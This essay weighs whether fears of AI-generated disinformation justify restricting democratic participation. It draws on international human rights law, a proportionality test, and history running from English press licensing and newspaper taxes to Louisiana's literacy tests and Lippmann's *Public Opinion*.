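# When Fears of AI-Driven Information Chaos Justify Limits on Democratic Participation

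## The argument for restriction and the conditions it has to meet

Democracy lets every adult citizen take part in public decisions, on the assumption that citizens can learn enough about public affairs to do so. Since the arrival of the printing press, people in power have argued that some new medium has broken this assumption and that the public's role in politics must therefore shrink. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, has revived the argument. The argument stems from a fear of information chaos, a state in which citizens can no longer tell reliable from false information well enough to judge public affairs.

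Misinformation is false or misleading content, and disinformation is such content spread on purpose. A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Deepfake phone calls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's Democratic primary. In September 2024 the US communications regulator fined a political consultant $6 million over the calls (Meese and Tan, *Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation*, 2026).

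Lawmakers have no agreed definition of disinformation. In her 2021 report *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression*, Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on free expression, reserves the term for falsehoods spread to cause serious social harm. The European Commission also counts falsehoods spread for profit, and other bodies ignore intent altogether. Where the definition depends on intent, a false clip becomes misinformation when someone who believes it passes it on. Prosecutors therefore have to prove a state of mind under a law against disinformation, while a law against misinformation lets them punish an honest mistake.

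### From a new medium to a smaller public

The argument for restriction runs in five steps.

1. A new medium spreads falsehood or passion faster than anyone can correct it.
2. Citizens cannot judge what they see.
3. Their decisions therefore endanger public order, or the country's survival.
4. Someone else can judge better.
5. So the public's part in politics must be limited.

Khan accepts much of the opening claim, that digital technology has given false information unprecedented scale, speed and reach. But she also reports that disinformation remains a small share of the information in circulation and that few people come across it. Four years later, Khan (2025), in *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age*, found that generative AI had interfered less in the 2024 elections than people expected, though she still called it an emerging concern. Models have improved a great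 deal since then, so her finding is weak evidence about the next round of elections. Cheap content also helps more than one side. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) describes both a foreign intelligence service that can now write disinformation with native fluency and a poor challenger who can now afford campaign materials.

The claim that citizens cannot judge has two versions, and people who make it often switch between them. The first blames citizens for being too ignorant or too excitable. The second blames their circumstances, because even a careful reader has no time to check every clip in a day's feed, and a good deepfake may pass the check anyway. The second version is more respectful and, for AI, more plausible. But it weakens the claim that someone else can judge better, since ministers and judges who watch the same clips can be fooled in the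 same way. Anyone who defends this version has to explain what the better judge has that the public lacks, such as forensic tools, classified intelligence or time, and why it can't be shared.

Advocates of restriction can point to real cases of danger to public order. False claims about the 2020 US election result encouraged violent groups to invade the Capitol, with dozens of injuries and five deaths. But the claims that Khan singles out came from the sitting president, Donald Trump, and a power to limit public participation in politics would often go to that same office.

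Even if all four premises hold, an advocate of restriction still has to show that informing the public would fail or come too late. Otherwise, the better judges could use their knowledge to inform the public instead of replacing it.

### What participation covers

Article 25 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), the main UN treaty on political freedoms, gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, to vote and to stand for election. The fullest account of these rights is *General Comment 25 (57)* (1996), an interpretation by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty. Under the comment, citizens take part by voting, standing as candidates, deciding questions by referendum, organising and pressing their views on representatives. After a vote, officials should count the ballots in front of the candidates or their agents,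 courts or similar bodies should be open to complaints, and governments should respect the result. Where a state lets citizens act directly, as with a popular initiative, it may not restrict that right unreasonably.

All of this depends on speech and access to information. A voter who cannot hear the opposition can still cast a ballot, but she cannot compare the choices on it. The Committee therefore treats free expression, assembly and association as essential conditions of the right to vote, so some limits on speech also restrict participation, even though they do not change who can vote.

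The dependence also gives advocates of regulation their strongest legal argument. Falsehoods can directly disenfranchise people. According to Khan, disinformation campaigns before Mexico's 2024 election left many voters unsure how to mark their ballots. In the Committee's view, voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind", and a state may restrict speech to protect the right to vote. This supports limits on those who deceive voters, but not on the voters themselves.

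### A scale of restrictions

Governments that fear information chaos can choose among measures of very different weight. The table runs from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | What it does | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Marks content as AI-made or disputed and leaves it in place | Speech, slightly |
| Takedown or blocked site | Removes a post, an account or a news outlet | Speech |
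| Internet shutdown | Cuts off a region or a whole country | Speech and access to information, for everyone there |
| Candidate ban | Keeps a person or party off the ballot | Standing, and the choice open to voters |
| Annulled result | Cancels votes already cast | Having a vote counted |
| Loss of the vote | Excludes some or all citizens from the electorate | Voting |
| Transfer to experts | Moves a decision to a body that voters cannot remove | The effect of a vote on that decision |

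The first three measures limit speech and information, and the other four restrict participation itself. The order is rough, since a measure like Mauritius's ten-day block on all social media before its 2024 election may distort a contest more than a ban on one marginal candidate would. Annulment is unusual because it can also protect the vote. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, observes in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) that a judge who annuls an election overrules the people's expressed opinion, but it insists that courts must have this power in case fraud has decided the result. It wrote the report after Romania's Constitutional Court decided in December 2024 to annul the first round of a presidential election. Transfers of power to experts vary just as much. Most democracies already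 leave interest rates to a central bank, and parliaments can usually take such powers back.

Few people today propose taking away the vote outright. The main exceptions are some philosophers who defend epistocracy, in which political power is distributed according to knowledge. In practice, governments use less extreme restrictions. Meese and Tan cite the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's count that, by the start of 2024, more than half the world's countries had laws meant to reduce the impact of false or malicious information online. Khan reports that shutdowns linked to elections rose from 5 in 2023 to 12 in 2024. The extreme measures still deserve attention because the argument for a takedown has no built-in limit. Its premises, that citizens cannot judge and someone else can, also support every harsher restriction.

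### Five conditions

Human rights law limits restrictions through a test of proportionality. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only by law, and only where this is "necessary" to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) interprets "necessary" to mean that the measure must be capable of achieving its protective purpose, be the least intrusive one that could, and be proportionate to the interest at stake. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) adds detail on appeals and emergencies. A group of international lawyers drew up these principles in 1984, and they are influential but not binding on states.

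For a government that wants to limit participation because of a new medium, the test comes down to five conditions.

1. Its advocates have shown the harm, at the size they claim.
2. The measure reaches that harm.
3. No milder measure would do.
4. Those who decide do not gain by it, and the people affected can appeal.
5. The measure ends.

Under the Committee's reading of Article 19, the burden of proof is on the government, which must show "in specific and individualized fashion the precise nature of the threat". The claim that "AI is destroying trust" would not meet this standard, but a record of calls telling voters in one state to stay at home could, though only as evidence of a harm of that size.

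For a measure to address the harm, the Committee asks for a direct and immediate connection between the speech and the threat. It is not enough that the speech is false, because banning false information is not in itself a legitimate aim. Shutdowns often fail to achieve the purpose governments give for them, which is to stop disinformation that could incite violence. In Khan's assessment, they hamper fact-finding and are likely to encourage rumours.

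Anyone who argues for restricting participation must seriously consider milder measures and explain why they would not work. Britain's election commission replies directly to posts that misstate voting procedures, Australia's keeps a public register of disinformation, and South Africa's runs a complaints portal with independent assessors and a right of appeal. The obvious argument against relying on such measures is that falsehoods spread faster than corrections, and it carries weight where the evidence supports it. If a fake recording is released the night before a vote, for example, a correction may come too late.

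The texts are explicit about appeals. The Siracusa Principles require a remedy against abuse of any limitation, and the Committee rules out laws that give officials unfettered discretion. The requirement that the people deciding on restrictions should not gain from them is not explicit, but it is easily inferred from the rules that officials may not use the protection of reputations to shield themselves from criticism, or national security as a pretext. Experience also supports it. Khan found that orders to block sites or remove posts during elections lack independent oversight and often target criticism of the government. In at least 21 countries in 2024, government agents and pro-government commentators spread false or misleading narratives. Critics of Serbia's 2023 elections accused the government of driving what they called "information chaos."

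The last condition comes from emergency law, under which a state must end exceptional measures as soon as the emergency allows and legislators must review them periodically. Ordinary limits on speech, such as libel law, have no end date, and few people think they need one. A restriction based on the novelty of a medium does need one, because people's knowledge of the medium and their ability to cope with it will change. Without an end date, such measures tend to stay in place. Uganda blocked Facebook during its 2021 elections and still had the block in place in early 2025.

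Proportionality also requires that a measure do no more harm than it prevents, so all five conditions should apply more strictly to measures that could do more harm. An official can withdraw a mistaken label within the hour, but a candidate wrongly kept off the ballot may never get another chance to contest that election. Evidence strong enough to justify a label can therefore be far too weak to justify barring a candidate.

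### Where the conditions are in dispute

One difficulty is that the treaty requires restrictions on expression to be "necessary", while Article 25 forbids only "unreasonable restrictions" on political rights. Read literally, this would require a government to have a stronger case for deleting a post than for removing a citizen from the electoral roll. Temple Law School's *United Nation Cybercrime Treaty Negotiations* reports that the Committee has in practice applied the same requirements whatever the wording. The Committee's comment on Article 25 also calls literacy, educational and property requirements for voting unreasonable, which rules out the most natural form of the argument for restriction. Established mental incapacity may justify exclusion, but a government may not make citizens pass an examination to vote because it doubts the public's judgment in general. The Committee is slightly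 less absolute about candidates. It does not accept political opinion as a ground for a ban, but it makes an allowance for the treaty's rule against using rights to destroy rights. That rule is close to militant democracy, the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of those who would abolish it.

Lawyers also disagree about whether governments should get the benefit of the doubt. Some courts, above all the European Court of Human Rights, allow governments a "margin of appreciation", meaning leeway to judge conditions in their own country. The UN Human Rights Committee allows no such margin for restrictions on expression and assesses necessity itself. A government that holds secret intelligence about a foreign operation will consider the Committee's approach naive, and its critics will answer that nobody can contest secret evidence.

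The hardest dispute is over harms that are unlikely but irreversible, such as a manipulated election that ends free elections. The legal texts weigh heavily against acting early. Article 4 of the Covenant lets a state suspend many of its obligations, including those on voting and free expression, in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". Even then, the Siracusa Principles require an actual, clear, present or imminent danger and do not allow measures imposed merely out of "apprehension of potential danger".

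A defender of precaution can object that this rule fails in the case that matters most, because by the time the danger is imminent it may be too late to stop it. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that a measure removes, and *C* the loss the measure itself causes. Acting is worthwhile when *r* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, so even a very small *p* can justify acting if *L* is large enough.

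The objection is sound but incomplete. Restrictions on participation can also be irreversible, because they weaken citizens' means of removing a government that refuses to lift them. If *q* is the probability of that outcome and *M* the resulting loss, the measure's expected benefit has to exceed *C* + *q* × *M*. The unamended formula would justify any restriction if *L* were set high enough. Nobody has a good estimate of *p* or *q*, and the officials who ask for the power to impose restrictions usually supply the figure for *p*.

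A reasonable middle position is to accept evidence of a mechanism and a defensible range for *p*, without requiring that a disaster has already happened, but to insist more firmly on mild, reversible measures and outside review. However, emergency law is designed for emergencies that pass, as wars and floods do, and the ability to generate convincing falsehoods will not. Legislators can give a measure against it a fixed term that they must vote to renew, but they cannot honestly promise that it will end when the danger does.

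## Licences, prosecutions and taxes on print in England, 1643 to 1861

Parliament brought back press licensing in 1662 with a law set to expire after two years, then kept renewing it. Based on the dates in Ronan Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008), licensing was in force for 27 of the next 33 years.

Between 1643 and 1861 English governments also controlled print by prosecuting authors after publication and by taxing papers until the poor could not afford them. These controls did not change who could vote, but few people could, and most took part in politics only by petitioning, meeting, and reading or writing about public affairs. By controlling who could print and at what price, governments therefore limited who could take part.

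### Who ran the licensing system

In 1641 Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court that had enforced censorship, and pamphlets multiplied. In June 1643 Parliament, at war with Charles I since 1642, passed *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, which opens with a complaint about "false, forged, scandalous, seditious, libellous" papers and secret presses. Under the ordinance, nobody could lawfully print a book or pamphlet without the approval of a licenser chosen by Parliament and an entry in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. Parliament chose twelve clergymen to license books of divinity and named them in *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers*.

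The Company also did much of the policing. Its officers, alongside Parliament's own, could search wherever they saw fit, break open doors, wreck unlicensed presses and arrest authors. The same ordinance protected the Company's exclusive right to print its own titles, so the searchers were also pursuing their commercial rivals. Others in the trade could see how useful such a position was, and in 1660 a group of printers asked the king for a separate company, arguing that nothing else would stop seditious books.

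The system was bad at suppressing pamphlets. In September 1647 Parliament had to pass *An Ordinance against unlicensed or scandalous Pamphlets* because such papers were still coming out daily in London. Scholars long believed that the early modern state controlled print tightly, and Jason McElligott (2023), in *The Theory and Practice of Censorship*, recalls that one influential historian compared it to Communist Russia. Most historians now think the state was too weak to exert that much control.

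After Charles II returned from exile in 1660, his government banned all printed news except two papers run by one journalist, Henry Muddiman. Under the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, judges and the Lord Chancellor licensed law books, the Secretaries of State licensed books on history and politics, and the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London licensed almost everything else. The Act also limited the number of master printers to twenty, to be reached as the existing ones died. Messengers with a royal or ministerial warrant could search for unlicensed books, but they needed a special warrant to enter a lord's house.

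### Why the government feared print

While the bill was in committee, the Secretary of State, William Morice, gave the Commons the king's reasons, saying that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been "a great Occasion of the late Rebellion". Charles II's father had been executed in that rebellion, so this reason was more than a pretext.

In Morice's account the danger was sedition, but Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor of the Press in 1663, objected to the public reading any news at all. He complained that year that a newspaper makes "the multitude too familiar with the actions and councils of their superiors" and gives them an apparent right to meddle in government. An old article in Utah Digital Newspapers quotes the passage, along with his proposal that convicted offenders should wear a halter for a hatband, or one blue stocking and one red. His objection would apply equally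 to a truthful press, so it is an argument against participation itself.

Defenders of licensing had a better argument than L'Estrange's snobbery, because a false pamphlet in the 1640s could help to get people killed. After Catholics in Ireland rebelled in October 1641, London printers sold atrocity stories that exaggerated the number of Protestant dead many times over. Those stories helped to turn Parliament against the king, and English soldiers later used them to justify massacres in Ireland. Print had also spread the manuals that encouraged Europe's witch trials. A correction to a false pamphlet might take months to reach its readers, or never reach them.

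But the order of events counts against the claim that free printing caused the civil war. The revolt that started the crisis broke out in Scotland in the late 1630s, when Star Chamber's strict printing decree of 1637 was in full force. The king then had to call Parliament to raise money to fight the Scots, and censorship collapsed in the political breakdown that followed. Once the quarrel had begun, pamphlets probably made it more bitter and helped both sides recruit.

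### Milton's reply and its limits

Nineteen years before L'Estrange's complaint, the poet John Milton had argued against licensing in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet written as a speech to Parliament. At least four of its arguments still come up in debates about online speech.

Milton's first argument is that a licenser can be as mistaken as the author, and that the job pushes him to pass only what people already accept. Licensing also fails to keep out bad ideas, which "break in faster at other doors which cannot be shut", and a ban makes a forbidden book more attractive. Milton adds that licensing insults the public, because a government that will not trust people with a pamphlet treats them as "a giddy, vicious, and ungrounded people". Licensing also weakens the public, since people who never meet a false argument never learn to answer one.

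Milton's argument rests on his confidence that truth will beat falsehood in "a free and open encounter". This empirical claim is the weakest part of his case. In 1678 an English clergyman, Titus Oates, invented a Catholic conspiracy to kill the king, and courts sent innocent men to their deaths before the public stopped believing him. The episode does not support licensing either, because Oates began spreading the story while the Licensing Act was still in force, and judges and members of Parliament believed it too.

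Milton also kept large exceptions. He would not tolerate "popery, and open superstition", or anything impious or evil against faith or manners, and he mainly wanted to protect differences among Protestants. He objected to censorship before publication but left the government wide power to punish afterwards. He accepted a rule that every book must carry its printer's name, and he thought that once a harmful book had appeared, the authorities should burn it and punish those responsible. The government used that power against Milton's own work in 1660, when one of Charles II's first acts was to order the suppression of two of his books.

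### After the licences

Licensing ended for good in 1695, mostly for commercial reasons. The Commons sent the Lords eighteen objections to renewing the Act, which are listed in the *House of Commons Journal* for 17 April 1695. The first was that the Act had "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made". Most of the others concerned trade, including complaints that the Stationers sold bad editions of the classics at extravagant prices and that imported books could rot at the docks while the importer waited for an inspector. A more fundamental objection was that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining them, and members pointed out what that might have meant for Protestant writers if the Catholic James II had kept his throne.

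Edward Clarke, who carried these objections to the Lords, was a close friend of the philosopher John Locke, and much of the list follows Locke's complaints. In a passage that Free Speech History's *1695* reproduces, Locke does argue from liberty, saying that a man should be free to print whatever he may speak and should answer to the law if he breaks it. But he directed most of his anger at the Stationers' monopoly.

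The government kept the power to punish. Judges had widened the crime of seditious libel until it covered nearly any criticism of the monarch or ministers, according to an essay from the publisher Gale, and a printer could face heavy fines or indefinite imprisonment. Joseph Hone writes in *Stop Press* (2021) that ministers also used a network of spies against the press.

Even so, print grew quickly. History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century* puts the number of newspapers printed in England at under one million in 1690 and fourteen million in 1780, a much faster increase than that of the population.

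England did not return to the civil war that Charles II's ministers had feared, but it did see disorder. Supporters of the exiled Stuart kings rebelled in 1715 and 1745, though they relied mainly on Scottish support and loyalty to the dynasty. In 1780 a petition against easing the laws on Catholics led to the Gordon Riots, in which several hundred people died in London. The petition's organisers used print, so a defender of licensing could fairly cite the riots as evidence. But the riots took up one week in 85 years of unlicensed printing, and licensing had not kept the peace any better.

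### Restriction by price

Parliament first taxed newspapers in 1712, at a penny for a full sheet and a halfpenny for a half sheet. The Peel Web's *The campaign for a free Press* calls the tax an attempt to curb newspapers, while *The abolition of taxes on knowledge* presents it as mainly a way to raise money, with censorship as a welcome side effect. The second view fits the early rates better, since a halfpenny tax did not make a paper unaffordable. But the rate rose to 3½ pence by 1797 and fourpence by 1815, which brought the price of an ordinary paper to sixpence or sevenpence.

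The journalist William Cobbett avoided the tax in 1816 by printing his *Weekly Political Register* on an unfolded sheet and selling it as a pamphlet for twopence. It soon had a circulation of more than 40,000, and others copied him. Ministers could prosecute such writers for libel, but juries did not always convict, and in December 1817 they acquitted the satirist William Hone in three trials on successive days. In 1818 an adviser complained to the Prince Regent that prosecutions only made men like Hone famous, and he wanted a law that would stop cheap papers from appearing at all.

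On 16 August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to hear speeches in favour of parliamentary reform. Cavalry rode into the crowd and killed at least fifteen of them, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Parliament responded in December with the Six Acts, which restricted public meetings as well as print. In the preamble to one of them, *An Act to subject certain Publications to the Duties of Stamps*, Parliament complained that papers exciting hatred of the government were being published in great numbers and "at very small Prices". The Act extended the fourpenny duty to periodicals that carried news or comment on church or state, came out at least every 26 days, and either cost less than sixpence or ran to no more than two sheets. Their publishers also had to provide a bond of £300 in London, or £200 elsewhere, against any future libel conviction. Two magistrates could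 impose the Act's £20 penalties without a jury.

According to the UK Parliament's record of the Lords debate of 29 December 1819, Lord Erskine opened by objecting that the bill treated every printer as a suspect, and that publishers would evade it by changing the length or timing of their papers. Lord Ellenborough, an ally of the ministers, was frank that the target was the "pauper press", which he said fed the poorest people a stream of falsehood. He saw no good in having "statesmen at the loom and politicians at the spinning jenny". Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, defended the bill more carefully, saying that more expensive papers were exempt and that publicans already had to give security for their good behaviour.

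Ellenborough's speech is a clear case of what Jacob Mchangama (2024), a free-speech advocate, calls "elite panic", an exaggerated fear among the powerful about how the public will behave. But the fear had some basis. In February 1820, less than two months after the Act passed, the police caught a group of radicals in Cato Street who planned to murder the whole cabinet at dinner. One of the plotters was a government spy who had encouraged the others.

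### What a newspaper cost a labourer

An English farm labourer in the 1820s earned roughly ten shillings (120 pence) a week, though wages varied widely between counties. The table uses that wage throughout. The untaxed price is the sevenpenny price minus the fourpenny duty.

| Paper | Price of one copy | Share of a 120-pence weekly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxed paper, 1815 to 1836 | 7d | 5.8% |
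| The same paper without the duty | 3d | 2.5% |
| Cobbett's cheap *Register*, 1816 | 2d | 1.7% |
| *Northern Star*, late 1830s | 4½d | 3.8% |
| *Daily Telegraph*, 1855 | 1d | 0.8% |

At the taxed price, a daily paper six days a week would have cost 42 pence, or 35% of the labourer's weekly wage. For someone earning £600 a week today, that would be equivalent to £35 a copy. The bond for publishing in London equalled 600 weeks of the labourer's wages, or more than eleven years, although the publisher lost the money only after being convicted and refusing to pay the fine.

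These figures somewhat overstate the exclusion, because skilled workers earned more and many people read a shared copy in the pub. But the Act did reach its main target, Cobbett's *Register*, which never again sold for less than sixpence while the Act applied to it. Cobbett lost readers at once. According to the Peel Web, national newspaper reading per head did not grow between 1815 and 1835, while it grew elsewhere in the world.

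The Act also allowed favouritism, because only the Attorney-General or a Stamp Office official could start a prosecution, and they often left friendly weeklies alone. Established publishers gained as well. In the UK Parliament's record of the Commons debate of 1 December 1819, the Chancellor of the Exchequer justifies the measure partly by the damage cheap pamphlets were doing to the property of the regular newspapers. The Stationers' Company had enjoyed similar protection under licensing.

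### Germany's version

The German states chose a cruder method in the same year. In March 1819 a student murdered the conservative playwright August von Kotzebue, and that September the Austrian minister Klemens von Metternich used the killing to push the Carlsbad Decrees through the German Confederation. Under the decrees, governments dismissed suspect professors, banned student societies, and censored before publication any work shorter than twenty printed sheets, or about 320 pages. They exempted longer books because they assumed, much as Liverpool did, that only short, cheap works would reach the part of the public they considered dangerous. They introduced the press law for five years, renewed it indefinitely in 1824, and kept it until the revolutions of 1848.

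### The unstamped press and the repeals

The British tax broke down in the 1830s, when campaigners for the vote began to print without paying it. The Peel Web counts more than 550 illegal journals between 1830 and 1836. Middle-class reformers such as Francis Place wanted the tax abolished for a different reason. They believed that cheap papers would teach workers the laws of economics and so discourage trade unions, machine-breaking and the burning of hayricks. Like the ministers they opposed, they assumed that newspapers would determine how their readers thought and behaved.

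In 1836 Parliament cut the newspaper duty to a penny and toughened the penalties for evading it. Legal papers became cheaper, but the illegal ones that had sold for a penny or two were driven out, so poor readers had to pay more for a radical paper. The *Northern Star*, the weekly of the Chartist movement for universal male suffrage, cost 4½ pence but still outsold many of its more moderate competitors.

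Total sales rose too, with the government issuing about 39 million newspaper stamps in 1836 and about 122 million in 1854. George Walford's *Taxes on Knowledge* quotes the historian Thomas, who wrote that the newspaper public turned out "much less radical than the reformers had anticipated". When the novelist Thackeray looked through fifteen of the cheapest papers in 1838, he found only two that tried to instruct their readers.

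Parliament ended the compulsory stamp in 1855 and the duty on paper in 1861. The *Daily Telegraph* was selling for a penny within months of the first repeal, and by the early 1860s it sold about 140,000 copies a day, roughly twice as many as *The Times*.

### How far the fears came true

Disorder did not simply follow the price of newspapers. The 1819 Act's tax may have helped keep the early 1820s calm, but cheaper bread and a recovery in trade could also explain it. In 1830 farm workers across southern England smashed threshing machines, and in 1831 a crowd burned much of central Bristol after the Lords rejected a reform bill. The fourpenny duty was in force throughout these years, although unstamped papers had begun to weaken its effect by 1831.

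The 1836 tax cut came before the most serious unrest of the period. In 1839 several thousand armed Chartists marched on Newport in Wales, and soldiers killed about twenty of them. The *Northern Star* had helped to build the movement, so the fear that a cheap political press would organise the discontented had some basis. But the Chartists were also angry because Parliament had just refused to consider a petition for the vote with more than a million signatures, and because the economy was in a slump.

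In 1848, revolutions broke out across the German states, where governments had censored the press for almost thirty years. In Britain, where anyone who paid the stamp duty could publish without asking permission, the Chartists held a mass meeting in London, delivered another petition and went home. The comparison is rough, because Britain differed from Germany in many other ways, including a Parliament that had already reformed itself once. It cannot show that a free press prevents revolution, but it does count heavily against the claim that censorship prevents it.

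The last tax on newspapers ended in 1861. The worst political disorder in England during the rest of the decade was a fight over access to Hyde Park in 1866, when a crowd of reformers pulled down the railings. The next year Parliament gave the vote to many working men in the towns. L'Estrange had correctly predicted that people who read the news would come to think they had a right to meddle in government.

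## Doubts about the competent voter, from the crowd to the "excess of democracy", 1895 to 1975

By the 1890s France, Germany and the United States had given almost all men the vote, at least in law, and Britain had given it to about three in five. People who distrusted the public could no longer keep it out of politics by making newspapers expensive. Many of them now argued that voters would judge badly whatever they read.

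### Le Bon's crowd

Gustave Le Bon, a French doctor and popular science writer, gave the most widely read version of this argument in *The Crowd* (1895). He had lived through the Paris Commune of 1871, when revolutionaries held the city for two months. Le Bon argued that people in a crowd stop thinking as individuals. Being part of a large group makes them feel powerful and anonymous, emotions spread among them by contagion, and they become as suggestible as patients under hypnosis. A leader, he thought, can then plant an idea by asserting and repeating it. Le Bon wrote that crowds act like "the microbes which hasten the dissolution of enfeebled or dead bodies".

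His evidence was mostly anecdotal. He told of the crew of a French frigate, the *Belle-Poule*, who were searching for a missing ship when they all saw a raft full of men signalling for help. The rescue boat found only branches covered in leaves. But the sailors expected to find survivors, which explains the mistake at least as well as crowd psychology does. Later researchers who looked closely at real crowds found their behaviour more purposeful than Le Bon had. The psychologist Stephen Reicher studied a 1980 riot in the St Pauls district of Bristol and found that the rioters attacked the police and a few chosen buildings, left most homes alone and did not take the fighting outside their own district.

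Le Bon extended his argument from riots to politics by claiming that people scattered across a country could become a crowd if one strong emotion gripped them all. He classed juries, parliaments and electorates with mobs. But a voter alone in a polling booth is not anonymous among thousands, and can catch other people's excitement only if something has already spread it. Le Bon did not think newspapers could spread it, because he thought they had lost the power to lead opinion and now followed it.

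He did not want to take away the vote either. He thought universal suffrage had become a dogma that nobody could overturn, and that a smaller electorate would choose no better. On general questions, he wrote, the vote of forty academicians is "no better than that of forty water-carriers". Modern defenders of epistocracy have to reject this claim.

### Louisiana's literacy test

Le Bon thought a smaller electorate was pointless, but Louisiana's Democrats were creating one. In February 1898 they opened a convention in New Orleans to rewrite the state constitution. According to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* (1964), the convention's president, Ernest Kruttschnitt, told the delegates that their task was "to eliminate from the electorate the mass of corrupt and illiterate voters". The stated grounds were voters' ignorance and corruption, much more than the conduct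 of the press.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill had made a respectable case for such a test in 1861. He argued that someone who cannot read, write or do simple sums cannot follow public affairs, and that anyone can learn these skills if the state first provides schools for everyone. Many Americans outside the South agreed with the general idea, and by History Matters' count, nine states there began requiring voters to read English between 1889 and 1913.

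Louisiana did not meet Mill's condition, since most of the state's children had no access to public schools, as the legal scholar M. Isabel Medina notes in *The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2015). About 61% of Black adults and 18% of white adults were illiterate. To vote under the new constitution, a man had to show a registrar that he could read and write, or prove that he owned property worth $300. He also had to pay a poll tax of a dollar a year. A "grandfather clause" excused any man from the literacy and property tests if he, his father or his grandfather had been able to vote on 1 January 1867, when Louisiana's Black men could not.

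Kruttschnitt was open about the purpose. At the close of the convention he asked what it mattered whether the test was "more or less ridiculous", since it let white men vote and stopped Black men. The charge of corruption was also insincere. 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898* recounts that the Democrats had themselves taken power through intimidation, bribery and stuffed ballot boxes. About a quarter of the delegates voted against the suffrage article, many because they thought it unconstitutional or undemocratic. The convention then put the constitution into force without a popular vote.

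| Date | Black voters on the rolls | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 1897 | 130,344 | Black men made up 44% of registered voters |
| January 1898 | 12,902 | New registration and election laws had taken effect |
| 1900 | 5,320 | The constitution had forced everyone to register again |
| 1904 | 1,342 | The Democrats had begun whites-only primaries |
| 1910 | 730 | Fewer than 0.5% of adult Black men were on the rolls |
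| March 1944 | 1,029 | The Supreme Court was about to outlaw whites-only primaries |
| March 1956 | 161,410 | Many registrars had not been using the test |

Black registration fell from about 130,000 to about 1,300 in 1904, the later figure coming from the Center for History and New Media's *One Vote Less*. About nine-tenths of the fall came before the 1898 constitutional convention met, as 64 Parishes shows, although people often attribute all of it to the constitution. Laws that the legislature had passed in the previous two years caused most of the fall, and they also removed more than half of the white voters. The constitution's distinctive effect was to let the white voters back in. By 1900 white registration had recovered to 125,437, while Black registration had halved again.

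Illiteracy cannot explain these numbers. In 1900 Louisiana had 147,348 Black men of voting age. If they were as literate as Black adults overall, about 57,000 could read, but fewer than a tenth of that number were registered to vote. The poll tax, violence and the registrars' discretion kept out people who would have passed a fair literacy test.

David Ryanes, a former slave who had voted for thirty years but could read and write only a little, sued over the restriction. In Medina's account, the trial judge, John St. Paul, had been a delegate to the convention, and Kruttschnitt was one of the defence lawyers. St. Paul refused to look at the convention's journal because he held that the framers' intentions were irrelevant, and the state's highest court decided that it could not hear the appeal. In this case, the officials who gained from the restriction also decided whether it was lawful.

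The US Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's similar grandfather clause in 1915. In 1921 Louisiana replaced its own with a rule requiring applicants to give "a reasonable interpretation" of any clause of the state or federal constitution that the registrar chose. For more than twenty years registrars hardly needed the rule, because whites-only Democratic primaries decided every election that mattered. After the Supreme Court banned such primaries in 1944, the Black share of registered voters rose to 15%. Segregationist groups then taught registrars how to use the interpretation test, and from the mid-1950s at least 21 parishes did so. In those parishes Black registration fell from 25,361 to 10,351 while white registration rose.

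When the federal government sued, the state produced no evidence and admitted that registrars had no definite standards to apply. Registrars had failed Black applicants far better educated than themselves. In 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court called the interpretation test "not a test, but a trap" and ruled it unconstitutional.

A defender of competence tests can answer that Louisiana's test was a fraud and that this doesn't discredit an honest one. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1959, when it allowed North Carolina to keep a literacy test as long as officials applied it equally. Ten years later, in another North Carolina case, it found that even an impartial test would punish Black adults for what the state had done, because segregation had sent them to worse schools. Congress had already suspended the tests in much of the South through the Voting Rights Act of 1965. In 1970, as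 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights records, Congress extended the ban to every state, and in 1975 it made the ban permanent.

### Lippmann's outsiders

In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann raised a different doubt about voters, which applied to everyone, including the well educated. As an army intelligence officer in the First World War, he had written leaflets to drop on German troops. The Bulwark's *Public Opinion at 100* describes the lies that the British government and press spread together during the war, such as the story that Germany ran "corpse factories".

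Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) begins with an island where English, French and German residents lived in the summer of 1914. A mail steamer came only every sixty days, so for more than six weeks after the war began, the islanders had not heard the news and went on treating one another as friends. Lippmann thought everyone is in this position most of the time. The world is too big to know directly, so people act on "the pictures in our heads", and their actions have consequences in the real world.

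He then explained why the pictures are so often wrong. Governments conceal things, and most people have only minutes a day for public affairs. Reporters have to squeeze complicated events into short messages, and readers fit what remains into stereotypes they already hold. Lippmann had tested this in 1920, when he and his colleague Charles Merz went through three years of coverage of the Russian Revolution in the *New York Times*, one of the best newspapers in the country. They counted 91 occasions on which the paper had reported that the Bolshevik government was falling or about to fall. They blamed the hopes of editors and reporters more than any conspiracy.

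If people act on the pictures in their heads, whoever controls access to the facts can influence what they do. Lippmann called this "the manufacture of consent". He thought the practice was old but that psychology and modern communications had greatly improved it. He did not believe a better press could solve the problem, because newspapers can report only what has become visible, such as a strike or a bankruptcy, not the slowly developing conditions behind it.

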